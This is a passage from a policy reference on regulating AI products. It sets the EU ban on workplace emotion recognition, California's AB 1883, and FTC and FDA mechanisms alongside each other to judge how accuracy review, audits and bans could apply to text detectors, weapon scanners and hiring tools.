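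### Warnings, a fine and a withdrawal

In 2022, before the EU ban, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (roughly €650,000) for using AI to analyse emotions in recorded customer service calls. The bank did this partly to decide which dissatisfied customers to call back. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions and to weigh employees' interests separately because of their subordinate position. This reasoning rests on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and would apply equally to software that read emotions from voices perfectly.

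In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove emotion labels from its Face service, which other companies build into their products. It cited the lack of scientific consensus on what emotions are, doubts about whether the inferences hold across regions and groups, and privacy. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had a year to stop using the feature. The decision applied only to Microsoft, so customers could still look for emotion labels from other suppliers.

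That October the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, warned organisations against emotion analysis before issuing any guidance on it. Stephen Bonner, its deputy commissioner, said such products "may not work yet, or indeed ever." The office had not yet seen one that met data protection requirements. Its warning did not ban the technology, but it threatened to investigate organisations that ignored the risks.

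In a May 2023 policy statement on biometric information, the FTC applied its existing powers to technologies said to determine a person's characteristics, including personality and demeanor, from the body. It warned that it is deceptive to base claims about real-world accuracy on tests that don't reproduce real-world conditions. For example, a vendor that tested its software on actors in a studio could not use the result to advertise how well it reads office workers' emotions on video calls.

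The statement also covers unfairness, which can protect people who never saw an advertisement. A business may be acting unfairly if it fails to assess foreseeable harms before collecting biometric information, or if it collects the information secretly. In December 2023 the FTC used its unfairness power against the drugstore chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged shoppers as suspected shoplifters. That system was used to identify people, not to detect their emotions, but the same approach could protect an employee whose employer bought an emotion detector.

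### What Article 5(1)(f) prohibits

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and bans a few practices. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits selling, putting into service or using AI "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to vendors and to the employers and schools that use their products.

The Act also defines emotion recognition narrowly, covering only inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behavior. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose, states that emotions include happiness, anger, embarrassment and satisfaction, but not physical states such as pain or fatigue. Detecting an obvious expression or gesture does not count either, unless someone uses it to infer an emotion.

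The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) apply these terms to specific cases:

| Use | Prohibited? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A call center tracks its employees' anger through their voices | Yes | It infers workers' emotions |
| The same call center tracks its customers' anger | No | Customers are not at work there |
| An employer uses emotion recognition in recruitment | Yes | "Workplace" includes hiring |
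| Software infers emotion from what someone writes | No | Text content is not biometric data |
| Software infers emotion from how someone types | Yes, at work or in school | Typing rhythm is biometric data |
| A university tracks students' eyes during an online exam | No, unless it also infers anxiety or another emotion | Gaze alone is not an emotion |
| A student uses an emotion-reading language app at home | No, unless her school requires it | She is outside an education institution |
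| An employer looks for signs of burnout or depression | Yes | General well-being is not a medical reason |

The Commission interprets both exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses must involve medical devices that carry the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity with product rules. The safety exception covers protecting life and health but not preventing theft. For example, an employer may measure the stress of someone operating dangerous machinery but may not use the results to assess performance. Any permitted use must also be strictly necessary, and the employer should consider less intrusive ways to achieve the same purpose.

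The article bans inferring emotions, so the hypothetical interview software from the start of this reference could lawfully count an applicant's smiles but not conclude that the applicant is happy. The Commission gives the example of a broadcaster that counts how often its presenters smile at the camera. A vendor could therefore sell a smile counter and leave the employer to decide that people who smile less are unhappy. The applicant would be no better off, though an employer who did this systematically would risk a finding that it was using the software to infer emotions.

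### Gaps in the guidelines and in enforcement

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. On some points the guidelines may depart from the Act's text. For example, they would let a call center use emotion recognition to train staff if the results never reach the human resources department and do not affect the working relationship. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that this exemption appears nowhere in the Act or its recitals.

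The definition of biometric data is a more serious uncertainty. The Commission uses the AI Act's broad definition, which includes facial data that software analyses without identifying the person. The GDPR's definition is limited to data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that, under another recital of the Act, the term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR. If the Court adopted the narrower meaning, many emotion recognition systems would fall outside the ban.

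It is also unclear whether the ban covers software that infers intentions, such as predicting from an employee's expressions in meetings that she plans to resign. Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority read it as covering intentions too, and the Commission rejects attempts to avoid the ban by relabelling anger as an "attitude".

Authorities have been able to enforce the ban since 2 August 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum post *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported in early 2026 that no authority had announced any action over a prohibited practice. National governments divide enforcement among several bodies. Under a bill Ireland published in February 2026, for instance, the Workplace Relations Commission would handle emotion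 recognition in employment.

The lack of cases could mean that employers have stopped using such software, or that nobody has found those who still do. New York City's experience with hiring audits suggests caution about assuming they have stopped. People rarely complain about a tool they do not know about, and an employer that breaks the ban has little reason to tell its staff.

California has since adopted a narrower ban. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a package of bills on AI at work, including AB 1883, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which cosponsored it. According to *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work* (Santiago, 2026), employers may not use AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict employees' emotional states, or to collect data on their nervous system activity. Certain federal defense, space and national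 security work is exempt. Penalties are at most $500 per violation, though courts can add punitive damages.

The California law may also cover some text analysis. Santiago reports that it defines surveillance tools to include systems that collect employees' communications, whereas the EU ban applies only to systems that use biometric data. But the Associated Press, in ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), described California's ban as applying to predictions from biometric data, so employers may dispute how far it extends.

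### Would the law allow a system that worked?

Recital 44 of the AI Act, which explains the EU ban, first cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition. It lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which match three of the criteria in the 2019 review. It then cites discrimination, the intrusiveness of the systems and the imbalance of power at work and in education.

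Article 5(1)(f) sets no accuracy threshold and has no procedure for approving software backed by good evidence. A vendor that passed every test discussed in this section would still break the law by selling its product to schools for inferring students' emotions. If invalidity were the only objection, an employer with good evidence should be able to use the software, just as a company with good evidence can get a genetic report through FDA review.

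The limits of the ban also make little sense if its only reason is that the technology is invalid. A program that misreads voices will misread customers as well as employees, but a call center may use it on customers. Outside work and education, the Act generally classifies emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings requirements but not a ban. *In the name of security (against science)* (Caso, 2025) criticises the EU for doubting the science in general and then prohibiting the technology in only a few settings.

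The limits make more sense as a response to unequal power. An employee who objects to monitoring may lose her job, and a student cannot easily refuse an emotion-reading app that her school requires. A customer who dislikes a company's phone line can often go elsewhere, and someone who chooses such an app can delete it. The Commission's training exemption fits this reasoning because it applies only if the results are kept from the people who decide on promotions.

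Mateusz Kupiec, a researcher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, argues in *Teaching without emotions* that the main reason for the ban is the imbalance of power, which even the most accurate system would leave in place. He therefore rejects some commentators' worry that the ban would lose its justification once the technology improved. His reading fits the article's terms better than a purely scientific one. But the recital gives both reasons, and a vendor with a valid product could reasonably use the scientific one to lobby for a change in the law.

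Emotion recognition raises a separate privacy objection. A worker who is furious with her manager can normally keep her expression neutral and say nothing, but a system that correctly detected her anger would expose something she had chosen not to reveal. Better validation would reduce the risk that a false reading unfairly denied her a promotion, but it would increase the risk to her privacy.

If emotion recognition software could accurately detect depression, an employer might use it to offer help earlier, but the Commission's interpretation of the ban rules out this use. However, a worker would have to trust her employer with the result, and she could get much of the same benefit by using a validated tool privately or seeing a doctor.

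The safety exception is harder to reconcile with the doubts about the science. It permits emotion recognition where a wrong answer could be most dangerous, such as when software fails to notice that a machine operator is panicking. Kupiec argues that it would be difficult for such uses to meet the GDPR's separate duty to keep personal data accurate, because nobody can verify an inner feeling. An employer relying on the exception would therefore need evidence of validity, even though such evidence cannot lift the ban anywhere else at work.

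## How the genetic and AI cases differ, and which mechanisms carry over

The FDA could let 23andMe back onto the market because it could specify what a good genetic report required, starting with at least 99 percent agreement with sequencing. The EU banned emotion recognition at work rather than set an accuracy standard for it. Whether a regulator can set such a standard for an AI product depends on conditions that genetic testing mostly met. Laboratories could check the answers, a person's DNA did not change, the buyer was usually the person tested, and the seller stated a particular use.

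### Checking the answer

Some AI products have a reference standard as good as sequencing. To test a text detector, researchers can watch people write essays and have chatbots write others. To test a weapon scanner, someone can carry a knife through it. In both cases, testers know the right answers in advance and can produce as many test cases as they want. Test cases are harder to get for rare genetic variants, for which the FDA accepts as few as three carriers because companies may not find more.

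Nobody can manufacture test cases with known answers for a hiring tool, so the answers have to come from employers' records, and someone has to choose which records count. Drug regulators face a similar choice. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, explains that the FDA and a drug's manufacturer agree on an "end point", the outcome that a trial will measure. An agency could choose an end point for hiring tools, such as a supervisor's rating after one year. But a tool that predicts supervisors' ratings may not predict sales, and the agency would be deciding for employers what counts as good work.

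In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) sorted 283 reported failures of AI and other data-driven products by cause, and one cause was that the task itself was impossible. They call a task conceptually impossible if nothing plausibly connects the data to the answer, as with software that claims to infer criminality from a face. They call a task practically impossible if the necessary data will never exist. Their example is predicting crime, because crime records depend on which victims report crimes and where police patrol. Hiring has a milder version of this problem, since employers never learn how rejected applicants would have performed.

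Raji and colleagues also cite critics of emotion detection in their discussion of conceptually impossible tasks. Calling the task impossible goes too far, because scowls and anger are linked, though weakly. The harder problem is that the system's answer can be checked only against the person's own account.

### Updates, buyers and uses

A person's variants stay the same for life, although researchers may revise what a variant means. A text detector can become outdated much faster than a genetic test, which is why the FTC's order requires Workado to have timely evidence. Suppose a detector recognises 95 percent of passages from the chatbots that existed when its maker tested it, but only 50 percent of those from a new one. Once the new chatbot writes 40 percent of the AI text that customers submit, the detection rate falls to 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 50 = 77 percent.

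Many sellers also build on another company's model. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has asked how device makers could detect and respond to updates they did not make, for example through contracts or technical controls. 23andMe did not have this problem because it used the same chip and software across its reports.

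The difference between buyers and the people they test matters even when a product stays the same. AI Now calls the first group "users" and the second "subjects". Raji and colleagues describe a UK case that shows what can happen to subjects. After the BBC exposed cheating on foreign students' English tests, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take the test. It classified 58 percent of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39 percent as questionable. The Home Office, which lacked the expertise to check the results, began cancelling visas. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1 to 30 percent. Of 12,500 people who appealed, 3,600 won, only some of them by disproving the accusation.

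A customer who doubts a genetic report can ask a doctor for a clinical test, but the students had not chosen the voice software and could not replace it with a better one. Full disclosure to the Home Office would have helped them only if officials had understood and acted on it. AI Now adds that medicine has further protections, because doctors must act in their patients' interest and insurers can refuse to pay for a drug that does not help. A recruiter has no similar duty to an applicant.

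Finally, device law applies to a product because of its medical purpose, and a general-purpose chatbot has no single purpose. AI Now points out that the makers of such systems are much less likely to make specific, testable claims. A text detector or a weapon scanner, by contrast, has one purpose, which its seller has to state to sell it. Even with narrow products, reviewers cannot foresee every use, as *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes about radiology devices, which account for most of the AI products the FDA has authorised.

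### Outside testing, review and minimum accuracy

The GAO's undercover method suits text detectors better than it suited DNA tests. With one $49 monthly subscription, less than the GAO paid for any single DNA test, a tester could have run 1,000 passages through Workado's detector and measured a detection rate of 53 percent to within about 3 points. Weapon scanners are harder to test undercover, because schools and stadiums buy them under contract and testers should not bring real knives into a school unannounced. With a site's consent, the testing is simple. If a tester carries knives through 59 times and the scanner detects them every time, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the scanner detects at least 95 percent of such knives (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05).

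Outsiders can mostly check hiring and emotion software only for consistency, as the Bavarian journalists did with their bookshelf. Such a test can discredit a score but not show that it is correct.

Regulators can require review before sale only if a law makes certain claims or uses trigger it. Medical AI is covered by such a law. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,250 AI devices, most of them narrow systems that its reviewers can still assess. No US law requires similar review for AI used in school security or hiring. If Congress passed one that was triggered by sellers' claims, some sellers would reword their claims to avoid review, as wellness companies do. This would be hard for sellers of weapon scanners, because no school would buy a scanner that was not advertised as finding weapons. Emotion software is easier to relabel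 as a measure of "engagement" or "attitude", so a law would have to cover its use as well as its advertising.

A minimum accuracy rule needs a reference standard and a decision about how many errors of each kind to accept. The FDA could demand 99 percent agreement for every genotype because a DNA chip makes few errors. The operator of a weapons scanner has to accept more false alarms to miss fewer weapons. An agency could require the scanner to detect 95 percent of a listed set of weapons while stopping no more than 5 percent of people, but elected officials or the school would have to decide how many needless searches are worth one found knife, because no experiment can determine that.

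The rule would also have to specify the setting at which a product is tested. Raji and colleagues report that the ACLU of Northern California used Amazon's facial recognition service at its default setting to compare members of Congress with a database of mugshots, and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that police should use a stricter threshold of 95 or 99 percent, although its marketing had used 80 or 85 percent. An agency should therefore test a product at the setting customers receive.

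A minimum validity standard for hiring tools would be much cruder. An agency could require a certain correlation with job performance, but a modest correlation may be valuable to an employer filling thousands of similar jobs and useless to one choosing a chief engineer. For emotion recognition, an agency could only require a minimum level of agreement with observers, who may be wrong.

### Comprehension, excluded uses and later exemptions

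Comprehension tests carry over more widely than any other part of the FDA's conditions, because they can be run without knowing whether a product's results are correct. A company could show 300 teachers a report that gives an essay an "87 percent AI" score and ask what it means. Many might think there is an 87 percent chance that the student cheated, which does not follow unless the company calculated the score using that class's rate of cheating. The same test would work for managers shown an emotion score of "angry, 0.7". Chatbots are harder to test, since each user receives different text.

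Understanding a score is not enough to protect the person it describes, because people may know a recommendation is uncertain and follow it anyway, much as participants in the hiring experiment went along with a biased AI.

Excluding a use requires control over the product after sale. The FDA could exclude cancer risk from 23andMe's early health reports because the company decided which reports to produce, but the seller of a text detector cannot see whether a teacher uses a score to fail a student. Warnings alone may do little. Raji and colleagues cite records showing that Las Vegas police used "non-suitable" images in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year. An exclusion therefore has to bind the buyer too, as the EU's ban on emotion recognition does.

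The FDA's practice of reviewing a company once and exempting its later reports would need some adjustment for AI, because regulators learn little about next month's model by reviewing today's. An agency could instead review the company's testing procedure, as the FDA did when it let 23andMe add BRCA variants that met agreed criteria. A detector company might promise to test its product on 500 new passages from every major chatbot within a month of the chatbot's release, publish the results, and withdraw its accuracy claim if the product scored below a set threshold.

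That would work less well for hiring tools. A tool that predicts who will be a good call-center worker may not predict who will be a good nurse, much as each new genetic report depends on a new link between a variant and a disease. For emotion recognition, there would be no suitable pass mark to put in the procedure.

### Orders, audits and bans

The FTC's substantiation rule applies whenever a seller makes an objective claim, so it already covers all these products. It has the same limits here as it had with genetic tests, and it is weaker against sellers who make only vague claims. Requiring sellers to publish their evidence, as 23andMe must, would make the rule less dependent on FTC investigations.

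Raji and colleagues observed in 2022 that audits of hiring tools concentrated on the four-fifths rule and rarely mentioned whether anyone had validated the product. New York City's law requires audits of the same kind. Auditors could check whether scores predict job performance, but one employer may not have enough data. If the scores of 40 new workers correlate at 0.3 with their later ratings, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.56, so the tool may have no predictive value. With 1,000 workers and the same correlation, it runs from 0.24 to 0.36. A vendor with many customers could collect that many records if the jobs were similar and the employers agreed to share their data.

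A ban does not depend on accuracy tests, but it also keeps good products off the market. That drawback is easiest to justify when better accuracy would not remove the objection, as when an employer uses AI to read workers' feelings. A ban on weapon scanners would make less sense, because better accuracy would answer the main complaint against Evolv's scanners. Schools could use a scanner that reliably found weapons and ignored laptops.

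| Mechanism | What it needs | Text detectors and weapon scanners | Hiring screens | Emotion recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undercover repeat testing | Access to the product and known answers | Met for detectors; scanners need a site's consent | Consistency only | Consistency only |
| Review triggered by a claim | A law, and claims that sellers cannot easily reword | No US law, but clear claims | No US law; claims often vague | No US law outside medicine; claims easy to relabel |
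| Minimum accuracy | A reference standard and an agreed balance of errors | Met once someone sets the balance | Partly met, job by job | Not met |
| Comprehension tests | A standard report and known readers | Met | Met | Met |
| Excluded uses | Control over the buyer | Needs a law that binds buyers | Needs a law that binds buyers | EU law binds employers and schools |
| One review, then exemption | A first review and a lasting test procedure | Procedure possible; no first review | Doubtful for new jobs | Not met |
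| Substantiation orders | An objective claim | Met | Met for specific claims | Met for specific claims |
| Validity audits | Independent auditors and outcome data | Met | Partly met | Not met |
| Bans | An objection that better accuracy would not remove | Weak case | Depends on the use | Strongest at work and in schools |

Text detectors and scanners meet more of these needs because anyone can establish the right answer without asking the product's maker or the person tested. But unlike DNA tests, they have to work against people trying to evade them, such as a student who rewords a chatbot's essay or an attacker who hides a knife in a laptop bag. A fair test has to include such attempts.

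### Proposals for an FDA for algorithms

The idea of copying the FDA predates most of the AI cases. *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposed a federal agency that would require approval for certain complex and dangerous algorithms and leave the vast majority alone. To get approval, a company would have to show that its algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use. Tutt wanted a single agency because the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an aircraft, and regulators in separate fields would not learn from one another.

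Tutt argued, mainly from the history of drug regulation, that Congress should regulate dangerous algorithms before they cause a disaster. In 1937 a drug company sold an untested antibacterial medicine dissolved in a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. The next year, Congress gave the FDA the power to review drugs before sale. It strengthened the rules again after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects.

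The history fits self-driving cars better than hiring screens, because people rejected by a screen may never learn that software made the decision. A screen that picks people at random could stay on sale for years without a scandal. There is then less political pressure for review, even though the argument for it is stronger, since Tutt argued that lawsuits and reputation correct harms too slowly when nobody can trace them.

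His sample standards show how hard it is to apply the word "effective". For self-driving cars, he suggested that a company show with 95 percent confidence that its algorithm would be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. Even with no fatal accidents, the cars would have to drive about 265 million miles to establish that. For software that screens job applicants, he suggested only that it not underrepresent any protected group by more than 20 percent. Choosing applicants by lottery would usually meet that standard, and it would also do well in New York City's audit. An agency with the power to refuse approval would therefore do little to ensure validity unless its standard for hiring tools included job performance.

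AI Now reviewed the FDA's functions with former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists. When it asked whether AI needs its own FDA, many of them answered "No, at least not in that exact form." In the resulting study, AI Now favors reviewing finished products in a particular use and judging their benefits alongside their dangers. It also argues that drug companies generated much of what the public knows about drugs because they could not sell them without evidence. Genetic testing supports this argument. 23andMe sold health reports for more than five years while its validation studies were unfinished, but it completed and published such studies for the reports it later sold with the FDA's permission.

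Other proposals start earlier in the supply chain. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on the FDA to propose oversight of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that regulators might eventually have to approve the largest training runs in advance. That proposal concerns dangerous capabilities, and approving a training run would not establish that a résumé screen built on the model picks good workers. AI Now doubts that reviewers could test a foundation model for safety and efficacy, because nobody knows all its uses.

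Raji and colleagues took a different approach and looked for laws that already apply to products that do not work. Two of these could fill gaps in the FTC's powers:

- Warranty law can give a buyer back roughly the value of the sale, which the FTC often cannot do. If a seller knows why a customer wants a product and the customer relies on the seller's judgment, the law generally implies a promise that the product is fit for that purpose. A school could make that argument about a scanner. The rule covers goods, however, so a company selling online software may argue that it provides a service.
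- Product liability law lets an injured person sue even if someone else bought the product. It could help a student whom a scanner failed to protect. But Raji and colleagues found that defective software had never led to a product liability verdict, and courts have been reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses. A rejected applicant would have a harder case than an injured student.

### The FDA's own trial of the idea

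The FDA is now considering how to review generative AI in medicine, which raises many of the difficulties that an agency for algorithms would face. After the agency's August 2026 discussion paper, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the FDA is considering an approach modeled on the training and licensing of doctors. A product would first take standard tests of clinical knowledge and safe behavior. The company would then check it in more realistic conditions, for example on real patients' data or in conversations with people trained to act as patients.

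The company would test the finished product, not only the foundation model inside it. Covington reports that the model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA information about the model, and that device companies could cite this information in their applications with permission. This would help a small company that lacks access to the developer's records.

The second stage matters because standard tests can miss some product failures. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warns that some problems may appear only in realistic use. But Lenz sees a gap in the FDA's approach because the paper does not explain how a company should define acceptable performance for a product whose answers vary. A company needs that definition before it can choose its tests.

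The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring suits a product that changes, but AI Now and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* both judge the FDA's oversight after sale to be weaker than its review before sale. Lenz writes that the FDA has offered this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. The monitoring might also require new legal powers, a question that the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open.

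AI that hospitals build for their own patients raises the same regulatory question as laboratory-developed tests. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centers develop and use. He thinks these models should be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices. Such a law would settle how to regulate hospital AI, a question the 2025 Texas ruling left to Congress for laboratory tests.

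### Cost and delay

The most common objection to approval is that it slows useful products. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson call the new proposals for licenses, audits and liability a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation" in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the FDA in October 2026 that badly calibrated rules for generative AI devices could delay patients' access, discourage investment and cede leadership to other countries.

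Delay is a serious problem for products that change quickly. The FDA allows itself 150 review days for a de novo request, during which a company that updates its model weekly would release 21 newer versions. A detector might be obsolete before the agency approved it. Tutt replied that some form of regulation is inevitable, and that without planning it will be a slow, piecemeal response to failures. This is a good argument for writing rules in advance, but not for making sellers wait for permission. Requiring companies to publish their test results on the day they launch a product, with penalties if the results are false or missing, would cause little delay.

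The cost of testing a claim depends on the product. Preparing 1,000 passages or carrying test weapons through a scanner is cheap compared with a clinical trial. Tracking the performance of 1,000 new workers is expensive and takes at least months, so a small vendor with a good hiring tool might never be able to prove that it works. AI Now, which is sympathetic to stronger regulation, concedes that the FDA's requirements have hindered competition among drug companies. An agency could reduce this effect by requiring less evidence for tools that only sort applications for a recruiter to read than for tools that reject people automatically.

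### Free speech

A rule that bars a company from advertising until an agency approves is open to a First Amendment challenge. AI Now suggests that a law might avoid some of the difficulty by requiring review before a product is sold rather than before it is marketed. It also discusses *Zauderer*, a Supreme Court decision under which courts are more lenient toward laws that make companies disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services. A detector's measured error rates would seem to qualify, although the agency would still have to justify the burden. The *POM Wonderful* ruling, which cut the FTC's two-trial requirement to one, shows that courts may reduce a requirement they find excessive.

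Chatbots are a harder case because their product is text, and an agency that judged their answers before release might be deciding what they may say. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that approval rules for advanced AI would be constitutionally sound, using the regulators of aircraft, drugs and nuclear power as models. Those industries' products don't write about politics, as a chatbot can. The argument is much more convincing for a weapon scanner, or for a chatbot that its maker sells as a treatment for depression.

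### Money, staff and legal authority

An agency also needs people who can judge the evidence. According to AI Now, the FDA's budget was $7.2 billion in 2024, while the FTC, which handles most AI cases outside medicine, had $430 million in 2023. But the FDA's budget also covers food, drugs and much else, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports that the agency has lost about 15 percent of its workforce as applications increase.

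Fees from companies could pay for more reviewers, but AI Now warns that they give an industry influence over its regulator. It cites an estimate that fees fund 65 percent of the FDA's work. Regulating AI would add another conflict of interest, because an agency would probably need cloud computing to test products, and the main American suppliers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, sell AI themselves.

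Congress would have to grant any new powers in clear terms. The Supreme Court ended deference to agencies in *Loper Bright*, and it also expects clear authorisation for rules of great economic or political significance. AI Now therefore advises that any law creating an AI regulator state its powers expressly. The FDA's loss in Texas over laboratory tests supports that advice.

Public testing would require less work from an agency than approval. NIST tests facial recognition algorithms without deciding whether anyone may sell them, and its results helped the FTC's case against IntelliVision. NIST or another agency could run similar tests of text detectors and weapon scanners. The agency would have to regularly add passages from new chatbots and keep some of the test material secret so that companies could not train their products on it.
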